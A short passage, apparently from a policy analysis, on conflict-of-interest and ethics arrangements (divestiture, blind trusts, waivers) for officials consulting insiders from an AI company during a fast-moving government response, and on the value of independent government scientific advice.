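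Without the reserve, the timetable would fail at about hour 6, when officials would start phoning people they knew at A and its rivals. The ethics lawyer would first see those people's shareholdings on Friday night, and nobody could arrange a certificate of divestiture or a blind trust before Monday. The official would have to choose between a hurried waiver and going without the insider's advice.

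Even with these arrangements in place, the former employee might go easy on her old colleagues or hope to work with them again. The main protection against that is the government scientist's separate advice, which would be weak if the scientist had never been allowed to study A's models before Friday.
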